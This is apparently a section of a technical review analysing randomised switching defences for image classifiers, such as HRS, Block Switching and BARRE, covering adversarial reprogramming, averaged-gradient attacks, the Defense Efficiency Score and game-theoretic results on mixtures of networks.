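### Using the network for another task

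An attacker may also want to make someone else's network perform a different task, rather than make mistakes. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker does this by learning a transformation of the input, without changing the network's weights. The owner then pays for the attacker's computation.

In the HRS test, which Wang describes on the code page, the attacker tries to make a CIFAR-10 classifier read handwritten digits. A trainable layer, similar to a convolution but with separate weights at each position, turns each MNIST digit into an input for the classifier. The classifier's ten classes stand for the ten digits in order, so if the first class is "airplane", that answer means "0". The attacker trains the input layer for 50 epochs by default. The test measures how many new digits the reprogrammed network reads correctly, and a lower number means a better defence.

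Switching makes reprogramming harder because one input transformation has to work on every path, and each path responds differently to images unlike any it was trained on. The HRS paper presents its design as an effective defence against reprogramming. However, the attacker has some of the same advantages that the defender has during training. No perturbation budget limits the transformed image, and the attacker can average gradients over thousands of digits and many random draws. Since the training length is fixed, the test partly measures how much switching slows reprogramming. A longer run or a larger input layer might recover some of the lost accuracy.

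### The price in memory and accuracy

Switching mainly requires more storage, while adversarial training mainly reduces accuracy on clean inputs. *AdvMS* (2020) combines the two methods by adversarially training several complete networks from different starting weights and picking one at random for each input. Its largest gain from switching came from adding a second network, and each further network added less. Strengthening the adversarial training also brought smaller and smaller gains.

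When switching was combined with adversarial training, neither method had to be pushed to the point where its drawbacks become large. With a PGD budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, switching among five adversarially trained networks lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to around 25% and lost less than 3 percentage points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training alone lost 15 points to reach the same attack success rate. The switching version stores five times as many weights.

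To compare defences by their cost in accuracy, the HRS paper introduces the Defense Efficiency Score (DES). It divides the gain in defence rate by the loss of clean accuracy:

$$\text{DES} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{defended}}}$$

Here $R$ is the defence rate and $A$ is the clean accuracy. Pin-Yu Chen told TechTalks that the aim is to gain as much robustness as possible when a developer accepts a 1% drop in accuracy.

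The 30 × 30 version of HRS raised the defence rate from 29.18% to 69.70%, a gain of 40.52 points, and lost 0.48 points of clean accuracy. The ratio of gain to loss is 40.52 / 0.48, or about 84. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper adds 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, to the denominator. This lowers the score to 40.52 / 0.68, or about 60, a reduction of more than a quarter.

The score is so sensitive because the accuracy loss in its denominator is close to zero. Repeated tests of the 30 × 30 network probably vary by about 0.23 points. The ratio without the constant would be 57 if the measured loss were that much higher, and 162 if it were that much lower. Averaging the score over several attacks does not help, because the accuracy loss is the same for every attack on the same defence.

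The formula is misleading when applied to the CW results on CIFAR-10 in the Block Switching and defensive dropout papers, where each undefended network had a defence rate of zero.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Gain in points | Accuracy loss in points | DES without constant | DES with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | 93.3% | 6.7 | 0.03 | 223 | 29 |
| Defensive dropout | 43.33% | 56.67 | 3 | 19 | 18 |
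| Block Switching, compared with the ordinary network | 22.2% | 77.8 | −0.42 | −185 | −354 |
| Block Switching, compared with its average sub-model | 22.2% | 77.8 | 0.24 | 324 | 177 |

SAP stopped fewer than 7% of the attacks but scores higher than defensive dropout, which stopped more than half in a separate study with a different network. Block Switching was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network trained for comparison, so its score is negative, as if it had made the network easier to attack. When it is compared with the average of its own sub-models instead, it has the best score in the table.

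DES also tends to be higher for small improvements that lose little accuracy than for large ones that lose more. If CW-PGD succeeds every time against the base model, the two-block HRS network with five channels per block scores about 30, including the constant, and the three-block network scores about 8. A designer who followed the score would choose the two-block network, although attacks on it succeed 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the three-block network. Whether the extra protection is worth four points of accuracy depends on the application, and DES doesn't account for that or for the 30-fold increase in storage.

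Chen's description suggests a more stable comparison. A tester could set an acceptable loss of clean accuracy, such as one percentage point, tune each defence until it reaches that limit, and compare the attack success rates directly. This avoids dividing by a tiny number and shows how often attacks still succeed.

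## Whether there is still a single model to attack

In the HRS paper, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can get around the randomness in SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise. These methods all disturb a single base model, so an attacker can turn the noise off, craft an adversarial example on the base model, and expect it to work on the disturbed versions too. A switching network uses what the paper calls decentralised randomisation, in which no path has a privileged position, so an attacker cannot use any single path as a substitute for the others.

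Later work supports the claim about older defences. SAP's accuracy fell to 0.1% when Dhillon and Carlini took their gradients from its base model. The claim about HRS depends on how much the paths differ. To support it, Wang and colleagues trained several networks with the same structure from different starting weights and ran CW-PGD on each. The networks were about equally accurate, but their adversarial examples lay in different places around the clean image. Wang and colleagues infer that each network has its own weak spots, so a successful attack on a random network must find a weakness common to all its versions.

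This evidence is weak. The plots show only two randomly chosen pixel values, so they can't show whether an example made on one network would also fool another. An attacker also doesn't need to fool every path, because an image that fools 600 of 900 paths succeeds two times in three.

### The fixed-randomness test

Wang and colleagues tested their argument with a fixed-randomness attack, in which the attacker switches off the randomness, crafts an adversarial example on the resulting fixed network, and tries it on the randomised one. With SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise, the attacker removes the random component and gets the base model. HRS has no such component, so the attacker picks one path and uses it throughout the attack. The switchers choose a path at random again when the network classifies the finished image.

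The results for CIFAR-10 appear only as plots. Against the older defences, the attack did about as well as EOT, which needed ten times as many gradient computations because it averaged ten draws per step. Against HRS, the attack did worse than the ordinary white-box attack, which computes its gradients while the network keeps switching. EOT was slightly stronger than the ordinary attack against every defence.

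The results for the older defences conflict with a claim in the Block Switching paper, by the same team. It states that an attacker cannot benefit from disabling the randomness of any stochastic network, because the example has to succeed on average over many draws and a fixed version is only one of them. But the base model of a noisy network is more than one version among many. If ω is the noise and $\bar\omega$ its average value, then for weak noise

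$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\nabla_x L(f_\omega(x),y)\big] \approx \nabla_x L(f_{\bar\omega}(x),y)$$

For Gaussian noise, $\bar\omega$ is zero, so the right-hand side is the gradient of the base model. Computing this gradient once gives roughly the average gradient that EOT estimates from many draws. The same holds approximately for dropout, which rescales the surviving outputs to preserve their average.

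Fixing a path in HRS gives the attacker one sample instead of an approximate average. The test therefore used a strong attack on the older defences and a weak one on HRS. In the 30 × 30 version, the path that classifies the image uses a different block 1 channel from the attacked path 29 times out of 30. The attack's poor result shows that examples made on one path transfer weakly to the others, but some changes to an image may still fool most paths.

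Carlini and colleagues suggest testing an attack by running it against one fixed random draw and judging the result on that same draw. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. They also warn that a huge number of possible draws may not make a defence much harder to attack, since an adversarial example that works on a moderate number of draws often works on new ones too.

### The average loss is a fixed target

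A switching network has no base model, but it does have an average loss. For $P$ equally likely paths, this is

$$\bar L(x,y) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} L(f_p(x),y)$$

The average $\bar L$ is deterministic, so a white-box attacker, who has the weights of every channel, can compute it and its gradient exactly. The switchers select the path that classifies the image, but they don't change $\bar L$.

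HRS therefore still leaves the attacker a target, but no base model to use as a shortcut. The attacker has to run many channels instead, though the extra work is moderate. As in a path-by-path accuracy check, each lower channel has to process the image only once. The attacker can then add up the gradients that reach each lower channel and send the total back through it in a single pass. In the 30 × 30 version, this covers all 900 paths with little more work than computing 30 ordinary gradients.

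An attacker can also average the paths' predictions and compute the loss from that average. Fu and colleagues tried this on R2S. On ResNet-18, it was slightly less effective than averaging the gradients, leaving 59.05% accuracy instead of 57.59%, but on WideResNet-32 it was more effective, leaving 62.1% instead of 64.98%.

### Two paths and one input

A network with two linear paths shows that the defence can fail completely even when attacks transfer weakly between paths. The input is (0.3, 0.3). Path 1 uses the first coordinate as its score, path 2 uses the second, and a positive score is correct. The gradients of the two scores are at right angles, and neither path has a special role.

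Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.4. The score of path 1 depends only on the first coordinate, so an attack on that path moves the input to (−0.1, 0.3). Path 1 is now wrong and path 2 is still right, so the attack succeeds 50% of the time when the network switches. The averaged gradient has equal entries, so an attacker who uses its sign lowers both coordinates by 0.4, reaching (−0.1, −0.1), and both paths fail.

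An ordinary PGD attack on the switching network would also succeed. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers the coordinate used by the active path. Once each path has been active four times, both scores are negative. The fixed-randomness attack does worse than the ordinary attack on this network, as it did against HRS, even though switching gives no protection against a capable attacker.

Now suppose that the whole change may have a Euclidean length of at most 0.4. Fooling one path takes a change of just over 0.3, but fooling both means lowering both coordinates by at least 0.3, which takes a length of

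$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.424$$

An attacker could fool the network every time if it always used path 1. When the network switches between the two paths, the attacker can fool it at most half the time, because no change within the budget fools both.

| Budget | Attack | Altered input | Paths fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per coordinate | On path 1 | (−0.1, 0.3) | One |
| 0.4 per coordinate | Averaged gradient | (−0.1, −0.1) | Both |
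| 0.4 in Euclidean length | On path 1 | (−0.1, 0.3) | One |
| 0.4 in Euclidean length | Averaged gradient | (0.017, 0.017) | None |

In the last row, the averaged gradient spreads the budget evenly and narrowly fails to fool either path, so attacking a single path works better. A tester who tried only the averaged attack would wrongly conclude that the network was perfectly robust at this budget. The average loss is a fixed target, but maximising it does not always fool the most paths.

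The example extends to more paths. If fooling one path takes a perturbation of length $m$ and the paths' gradients are all at right angles, fooling $k$ paths at once takes a length of $m\sqrt{k}$. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is about 3.2 times the average that the CW attack needed to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the Block Switching experiments. By this estimate, the budget would be enough to fool about ten networks at once, even if they had no weaknesses in common.

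That may help explain how CW-PGD succeeded 85.5% of the time against the HRS version that switches among five separately trained networks. When Wang and colleagues tested this version with smaller budgets, the success rate was 5.6% at 1/255, 16.4% at 2/255, 46.7% at 4/255 and 76.7% at 6/255. The estimate allows an attack at 4/255 to fool two or three of the five networks, which fits the measured rate. The calculation is rough, since real networks are not linear and an ℓ∞ attack cannot put its whole length in the most useful direction. Smaller budgets also make each individual network harder to fool, so switching is not the only reason for the lower rates.

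### What separately trained networks have in common

The right angles in the example are an assumption. Real paths have the same architecture and learn from the same images, so they are likely to rely on some of the same patterns. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, measured how far adversarial examples transfer as a result. Their CIFAR-10 networks had the same numbers of filters and units as the HRS base model. They ran a targeted CW attack on one network, then tried the results on another network trained from different starting weights and on a copy of the attacked network with a little Gaussian noise added to its weights.

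A higher κ makes the attack push further past the decision boundary. The last three columns give accuracy on the attacked images. Accuracy on clean images is about 84%.

| κ | Mean ℓ2 length | Attacked network | Separately trained network | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.332 | 0% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0% | 78.9% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0% | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1.153 | 0.1% | 58.9% | 7.1% |

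The noisy copy supports the argument against older defences. Its protection disappeared once the attack pushed examples more than slightly past the decision boundary, because the copy was still nearly the same network. Training the networks separately protected them much better, but this protection also weakened as the changes grew. At the highest κ, examples made on one network lowered another's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

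The separately trained network came from a pool of ten that included the attacked one. The results varied so little over ten repeats that the network tested was probably never the attacked one. A defence that switched among all ten would pick the attacked network a tenth of the time, and so lower the 81.6% to about 73%.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked ten networks together and tested the resulting examples on other networks from a pool of 100. The examples transferred poorly at κ = 0 but much better from κ = 10 upwards. Fooling ten networks took larger changes than fooling one, and those changes often worked on networks outside the attacked group. Their defence assumes that the attacker sees only some of the networks. A white-box attacker on HRS has all the channels, so the attack doesn't need to transfer to unseen ones.

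Transfer also depends on the data: with networks of the same widths, adversarial examples transferred more easily on a collection of German traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a smaller spread in the trained weights. But spread in the weights is a doubtful measure of how much networks differ, since reordering a layer's units changes the weights without changing any prediction.

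The training method seems to matter as well. Fu and colleagues made adversarial examples on subnetworks of one randomly initialised ResNet-18 and tested them on subnetworks of another with different random weights. Accuracy on these examples was 62.0% to 69.9%, depending on the share of weights the subnetworks kept. Accuracy was similar, at 60.2% to 66.9%, on examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training, but higher, at 70.7% to 79.2%, on examples from a network trained only on clean images. Networks prepared to resist attacks thus shared more weaknesses with each other than with a normally trained network, even when their weights were unrelated.

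For subnetworks that kept 20% of the weights, a direct attack lowered accuracy from about 79% to 48%. An attack transferred from the other random network lowered it only to 68%, about a third as large a drop.

### Shared channels and a shared upper part

Paths that share a channel can also share its weaknesses. A more detailed version of the fixed-randomness test would measure this effect in HRS. A tester could craft an adversarial example on one path, try it on all the others, and report separate success rates for paths that share the original path's lower channel, its upper channel or neither. A high rate only among paths with the same lower channel would point to shared features. A high rate among paths that share neither channel would mean that separately trained channels have weaknesses in common.

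In Block Switching, all paths share the same upper part, which turns features into class scores. An attacker can study that part once and look for an image that makes every channel produce features the upper part assigns to the wrong class. This may still be difficult because each channel responds to the image differently, but it would be easier if the second phase of training had made the channels more alike. Comparing how well adversarial examples transfer between the five sub-models before that phase, and between the five finished paths after it, would show whether the channels had become more alike.

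### Random draws of a diffusion model

The best evidence that averaging leaves part of the problem unsolved comes from a different kind of randomised defence, which uses a diffusion model. This is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images step by step. The defence adds random noise to an incoming image and uses the model to remove it before the image goes to an ordinary classifier. Each draw of the noise gives a different fixed computation, as each path does in HRS.

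In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) argue that EOT is best understood as a transfer attack. The attacker follows a gradient averaged over many draws, which is roughly the gradient of the whole ensemble, but the defence classifies the image with a single new draw. Averaging makes the gradient more stable but doesn't remove this mismatch.

The directions of adversarial changes made under two different fixed draws had a mean correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean identical directions. An EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the attack made for one particular draw. The accuracy tests used CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and clean accuracy was about 86%.

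| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Made on one fixed draw, tried on another | 77.4% |
| PGD with a new draw at each step | 71.9% |
| EOT | 59.3% |
| Made and tried on the same fixed draw | 23.7% |

The first three attacks come in the same order of strength as they did against HRS. The fourth differs from the fixed-randomness test in the HRS paper because it also fixes the draw when the defence classifies the image. Liu and Wei treat the 23.7% as the defence's true robustness and attribute the rest to gradients that mislead the attacker. That is too strict if the defence uses a fresh draw each time, since an attacker can't know that draw in advance. The best possible attack on the random defence should leave between 23.7% and 59.3%. That gap may be due partly to real protection and partly to EOT missing changes that would fool most draws.

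A geometric model in the same study helps to separate these two explanations. The model assumes that, for a given draw, a change fools the classifier when its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a threshold γ, so the successful directions form a cap around that direction. Liu and Wei tested the model on an undefended classifier by rotating changes from random directions towards the adversarial one. For most images, accuracy fell abruptly at some point in the rotation, as the model predicts.

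The two-path example follows the same rule exactly, with γ = 0.3. If the Euclidean budget is 0.4, each cap extends about 41 degrees from its centre. The centres are 90 degrees apart, so the caps do not overlap and no change within the budget fools both paths. A slightly larger budget would make them overlap.

A single adversarial example can fool every draw even when their adversarial directions are nearly perpendicular, if the attack budget is large enough. Suppose the draws share a threshold $\gamma$, the length of the shortest change that fools any one of them. In the simplest symmetric case, the shortest change that fools them all has length $\gamma/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the mean resultant length of their adversarial directions. With an average correlation of 0.08 and an unlimited number of draws, $\rho$ is $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.28, so this change would be about 3.5 times as long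 as the shortest one for a single draw.

In this simple model, 0.29 is also the highest correlation that averaging can reach with a new draw's adversarial direction. Averaging ten draws would give about 0.20. Liu and Wei measured 0.17, so a more thorough attack may well do better. They predict that EOT with many more samples would lower accuracy further. Even that attack would be poorly aligned with the best attack on any one draw.

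## What a random choice among networks can gain

How much a random choice among paths can gain depends on how many of them one altered image can fool. Game theory gives an exact way to state this. The defender first picks a probability for each path. The attacker, who knows these probabilities, then picks one perturbation for each image, and only afterwards do the switchers draw the path that classifies it. If path $i$ has probability $\alpha_i$, the expected accuracy on an image $x$ with label $y$ is

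$$1-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

The sum is the total probability of the paths that δ fools. If all $K$ paths are equally likely, expected accuracy is one minus the largest share of paths that a single allowed perturbation can fool.

Suppose three equally likely paths classify the clean image correctly, and each has one weakness that the others lack.

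| Perturbation | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Wrong | Right | Right | 67% |
| b | Right | Wrong | Right | 67% |
| c | Right | Right | Wrong | 67% |

The attacker can do no better than 67%. If the budget also allowed a perturbation that fooled all three paths, the attacker would use it and expected accuracy would be zero. The same two extremes apply to any number of paths.

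| Paths | No two paths share a weakness | All paths share one weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% |
| 30 | 96.7% | 0% |
| 900 | 99.9% | 0% |

For the 30 × 30 version of HRS, 96.7% is a more realistic upper limit than 99.9%, because a perturbation that misleads one lower channel can fool all 30 paths through it. The adversarial risk is the error rate under the best attack, averaged over all images, and equals 100% minus the robust accuracy.

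### Why a mixture can beat a fixed classifier

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, used this game to argue for randomness. They proved that if neither side randomises and each attack carries a small penalty, the game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side always wants to change its strategy. The defender can always answer the best attack with a better classifier, which the attacker can then answer with a new attack.

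They also proved that for any fixed classifier $h_1$, some random mixture has a lower risk once the attacker's penalties are subtracted. The defender builds it by finding the best attack on $h_1$ and then the classifier $h_2$ that does best on the attacked data. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability α and $h_2$ otherwise, and an attack that works on one fails on the other.

The theorem assumes two classes, an attacker who does not randomise, and a penalty for each attack. In one version, the attacker gains one point per error and loses λ points for each image changed, and α must be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, a successful attack gains 0.8 points when $h_1$ is used alone. Against the mixture, the same attack works 90% of the time and gains 0.7 points on average. The mixture also lets the attacker fool only $h_2$ on some images, but those attacks work 10% of the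 time and lose 0.1 points on average, so they are not worth making.

The usual tests of defences do not penalise changes within the budget, and an attacker would also exploit the new weaknesses. The theorem does not cover that case, and it gives no minimum size for the improvement. Its mixture also gives $h_1$ more than half the probability, whereas HRS chooses all paths with equal probability.

A drawn example in the same paper illustrates that free attacks do not always cancel the benefit. In it, the attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. A fifty-fifty mixture makes six of the original eight attacks work only half the time and adds three new ones that also work half the time, so the attacker succeeds on 6.5 points on average.

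### When both sides randomise

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) allows the attacker to randomise as well. In its introductory example, the inputs are points on a line. Half the data lies at 0 and is labelled −1. The other half is labelled +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. Classifier 1 answers +1 only to the left of −0.5, and classifier 2 answers +1 only to the right of 0.5.

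Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack. Choosing between them by coin flip lowers the adversarial risk to 75%. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on the outer points by moving them to 0. But if the attacker moves a point at 0 to the left, it fools only classifier 1, and if the attacker moves it to the right, it fools only classifier 2.

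If the attacker always moved these points to the right, the defender could use classifier 1 every time and reduce the risk to 50%. The attacker can prevent this by flipping a coin for each point. Neither side can then improve its result by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria of this kind exist under mild conditions, whatever the data. When the defender has a finite set of classifiers, as in HRS, an exact equilibrium exists. They also showed that an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities does no better by randomising than by choosing the single best perturbation for each image.

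The theorem guarantees that a best set of probabilities exists, but the risk may still be high even with those probabilities. In the accompanying CIFAR-10 experiments with a budget of 8/255, mixtures of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks were only a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single network. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training a mixture of four took twelve times as long.

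Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, developed a training method that adjusts the networks and their probabilities together. They proved that an idealised version with infinitely small steps converges to a mixed equilibrium. The proof does not cover real training, which takes larger steps and uses only a few networks.

### When switching beats the best network

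A defender who already has several networks needs to know whether switching among them is better than always using the best one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave a complete answer for two networks. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $s$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. Switching helps exactly when

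$$s > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

A fifty-fifty choice is then best, and its risk is $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-s)$. If the networks have risks of 50% and 54% and $s$ is 10%, switching lowers the risk to 47%. If $s$ is only 3%, switching gives 50.5%, so the defender should always use the first network.

With three networks, equal probabilities can be a poor choice. Suppose one perturbation fools networks 2 and 3, another fools only network 1, and none fools all three. With equal probabilities, the attacker can succeed two-thirds of the time. If network 1 has a probability of one half and the others have a quarter each, the attacker succeeds half the time. For larger sets, Dbouk and Shanbhag provide an algorithm that repeatedly attacks the ensemble and shifts probability away from the networks that fail most often.

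They also derived limits for any number of networks. With the risks in ascending order, every random choice among $K$ networks satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta\;\le\;\eta_K$$

The upper limit means switching is never worse than always using the weakest network. An ensemble that averages its networks' class scores has no such guarantee. If an attacker can fool each of five networks every time, the risk of switching among them lies between 20% and 100%. CW-PGD succeeded 85.5% of the time against the HRS version that switches among five separate networks. That rate is much closer to the upper limit, even though the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

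Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the two-network condition to any mixture. For each image, they add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that an attacker could fool one at a time, and subtract the largest total that a single perturbation can fool. They call the result the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. If $\pi$ is the gap, the risk of the mixture is

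$$\eta = \sum_i \alpha_i\eta_i - \mathbb{E}[\pi]$$

A mixture therefore has lower risk than its best member when the average gap is larger than the members' average risk minus the best member's risk.

The gap can range from zero to one. It is one, for example, when infinitely many linear classifiers surround one data point and an attacker can fool any of them, but no single perturbation fools two. A random choice then reduces the risk from 100% to zero. The gap is zero when the classifiers have parallel decision boundaries, because a perturbation that crosses the furthest boundary within reach also crosses the nearer ones. Switching then has no advantage over the best classifier.

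### Training networks to fail separately

Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, is designed to keep each network's risk low while increasing the share of images on which the networks need different perturbations. It starts with ordinary adversarial training of one network. Each new network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble, including the new network. The method updates the probabilities of choosing each network at regular intervals.

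The table compares BARRE with a simple alternative that adversarially trains each network on its own, from a different random start. It gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, under an attack designed for randomised ensembles.

| Network | One network | Random choice, separate training | Random choice, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five copies | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
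| MobileNetV1, five copies | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four copies | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Switching among independently trained networks accounted for 71% to 91% of BARRE's improvement over a single network. BARRE's coordinated training added 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

The improvement is small compared with the theoretical limit. Two ResNet-18 networks trained with BARRE had 50.51% robust accuracy. If they were equally robust, the two-network formula implies that the attacker needed different perturbations on only about 3.6% of images. Dbouk and Shanbhag say this share is hard to raise because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

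BARRE's clearest advantage is its low computation per prediction. MRBoost, which averages the outputs of all its networks, had 52.15% robust accuracy with four ResNet-18 networks, almost the same as BARRE's 52.13%. MRBoost used four times as much computation per image but was more accurate on clean images (85.07% compared with 83.54%).

### Random choice or a vote

A defender with enough compute to run every path could also take a majority vote. The next table compares the two methods for three paths, assuming that the fooled paths agree on the wrong label.

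| Most paths that one perturbation fools | Random choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 67% | 100% |
| Two | 33% | 0% |
| Three | 0% | 0% |

When the three paths have separate weaknesses, voting raises expected accuracy on the image from 67% under random choice to 100%, but takes three times the computation. When one perturbation can fool two of them, voting lowers expected accuracy from 33% to zero. Pinot and colleagues similarly say that a majority overrides all other votes, while every classifier keeps its influence under random choice.

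The published results for HRS do not show whether random switching or a vote among the paths would be better. CW-PGD's success rate of 54.5% could mean that it fooled all the paths on 54.5% of images and none on the rest, in which case a vote would do equally well. If it instead fooled 54.5% of the paths on every image, a vote would fail every time. To tell these cases apart, a tester would need the share of paths fooled on each image.

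A vote can also use a threshold other than one half. For problems with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers +1, and let $h^{t}$ be the fixed rule that answers +1 whenever $h(x)$ exceeds $t$. For a finite set of paths,

$$\eta(h)=\int_0^1 \eta(h^{t})\,dt \;\ge\; \min_{t}\,\eta(h^{t})$$

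With three equally likely paths, there are three such rules, which answer +1 when at least one path does, when at least two do, or when all three do. The risk of random choice is the average of their three risks, so the best rule, which need not be the majority vote, has a risk no higher than that of random choice.

The coin-flip example from Meunier and colleagues shows how this works. A rule that answers +1 when either classifier does has a risk of 100%. A rule that requires both to answer +1 has a risk of 50%, which is lower only because the rule always answers −1. The two risks average 75%, exactly the risk of the coin flip.

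These fixed rules generally need the output of several paths, so random choice may still be better when a defender can run only one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also identify cases where randomness adds nothing even then. One condition is that every union or intersection of the regions that the available classifiers assign to class +1 is itself the +1 region of an available classifier. The set of all possible classifiers meets this condition, but a small collection of trained networks generally does not.

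### More than two classes

The two-class result fails when there are more than two classes. Suppose, for example, that there is one image from each of classes A, B and C, and that an attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image, but not all three. There are then three of these shared altered images, one for each pair.

A fixed classifier must give each meeting point a single label. An image is safe only if both of its meeting points carry its own label, which is possible for at most one of the three images. The attacker therefore fools the classifier on at least two of them, so its risk is at least 67%. A random classifier can label each meeting point by choosing with equal probability between the classes of the two images that share it. It is then wrong half the time on every image, which lowers the risk to 50%.

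CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem does not show that a fixed classifier could match HRS there. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used ideas from graph theory to study multiclass problems with discrete data. They concluded that randomisation can play a crucial role in robustness when there are more than two classes.

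### Fixing the draws in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general method for converting a randomised defence into a fixed one. The defender draws several settings of the randomness once, stores them, and answers every query with the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The same image then always gets the same label, which matters for critical decisions.

Suppose a randomised defence labels a certain altered image correctly in 60% of draws. A majority vote of 101 stored draws would then be about 98% likely to be correct. If the defence were right in only 40% of draws, the vote would almost always be wrong. Both results assume that the attacker chose the image before the defender made the draws. A white-box attacker who knows the stored draws can look for an image on which their vote fails.

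HRS doesn't need stored samples, because a defender can take a vote over all 900 paths for little more computation than 30 ordinary predictions.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (RESSAP; Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) combines random choice with voting. RESSAP trains several classifiers on different selections of the input features. For each query, it draws a random subset of the classifiers and adds up their predicted probabilities. The tests used ten classifiers, with about a third of them drawn for each query, against a black-box attacker who saw only the predicted labels.

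The attack succeeded every time against the original classifier, 35.63% of the time against the design without random selection, and 32.49% of the time against the full design. Random selection therefore contributed little to the improvement, and clean accuracy was 96.5% with or without it. Choosing the features carefully mattered much more, since the attack succeeded 51.45% of the time without that step. The data consisted of 600 artificial examples in two classes, so the difference of about three points from random selection could be due to chance.

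### What bottom-up training leaves unchecked

Bottom-up training gives all the channels in a block the same structure, training data and procedure, so the paths should have similar adversarial risks. None of them is trained on adversarial examples, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can probably fool nearly every path when attacking it alone. If so, the paths' risks are nearly equal, and random choice gives an advantage whenever some images require different perturbations for different paths.

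The size of that advantage depends on how much the paths' weaknesses overlap, which bottom-up training neither controls nor measures. Any difference in weaknesses comes from the random starting weights and the order of the training images. By contrast, BARRE and Ensemble-in-One train networks or paths on adversarial or altered images made against other networks or paths.

Networks with similar clean accuracy can still share the same weaknesses. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied collections of models with nearly equal accuracy, mainly decision trees and linear models. They found that switching to another model after detecting an attack was more effective when the models were more diverse. Greater diversity also let an attacker with access to the models reconstruct more of the training data, which may also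 be a risk of storing many different channels.

HRS draws its channels with equal probability, which is another untested choice. If several lower channels share a weakness, drawing them less often may improve the defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm could find better probabilities for an existing network without retraining it.

A tester could estimate the matching penny gap for HRS by attacking each path in a sample separately, with at least one path for each lower channel, and then searching for the single perturbation that fools the most paths in that sample. The search needs a strong attack, because if it misses the best shared perturbation, the gap will look larger than it is and switching will seem more protective than it is.

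## Attacks that average over the paths

Wang and colleagues attacked HRS with EOT, which averages over random draws, and found it only marginally more successful than the ordinary white-box attack. They took this as evidence that HRS's protection does not come from obscured gradients.

Wang and colleagues used ten draws per step because a pilot test showed no significant benefit from more. In the same test, the attack succeeded nearly every time with one draw against some of the older defences. This left EOT no room to improve the attack, which made those defences seem insensitive to it. To illustrate this, they added a Gaussian-noise defence with three times the usual noise.

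PGD and CW-PGD succeeded against HRS only about half the time at a budget of 8/255, so there was room for stronger attacks. Either few perturbations within the budget fool more of the paths, or the attacks failed to find them. The attack settings make it hard to tell which.

### How the settings could bias the result

The most doubtful setting is the step size of 0.1. In the HRS paper's definition of the CW attack, pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel move by up to 0.031 in either direction, so the permitted range is 0.063 wide. A signed step of 0.1 overshoots this range from any starting point, and clipping then puts the pixel at one end. The pixel's final value therefore depends only on the sign of the last gradient.

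PGD needs small steps to combine the gradients of many paths. In the earlier example, increasing a pixel helps the attack on three of five channels. If all five gradients are equally strong, small steps move the pixel the right way on balance. With oversized steps and one draw per step, the pixel ends at the wrong limit 40% of the time. Averaging ten draws per step reduces this to about 27%, and averaging 100 to about 2%.

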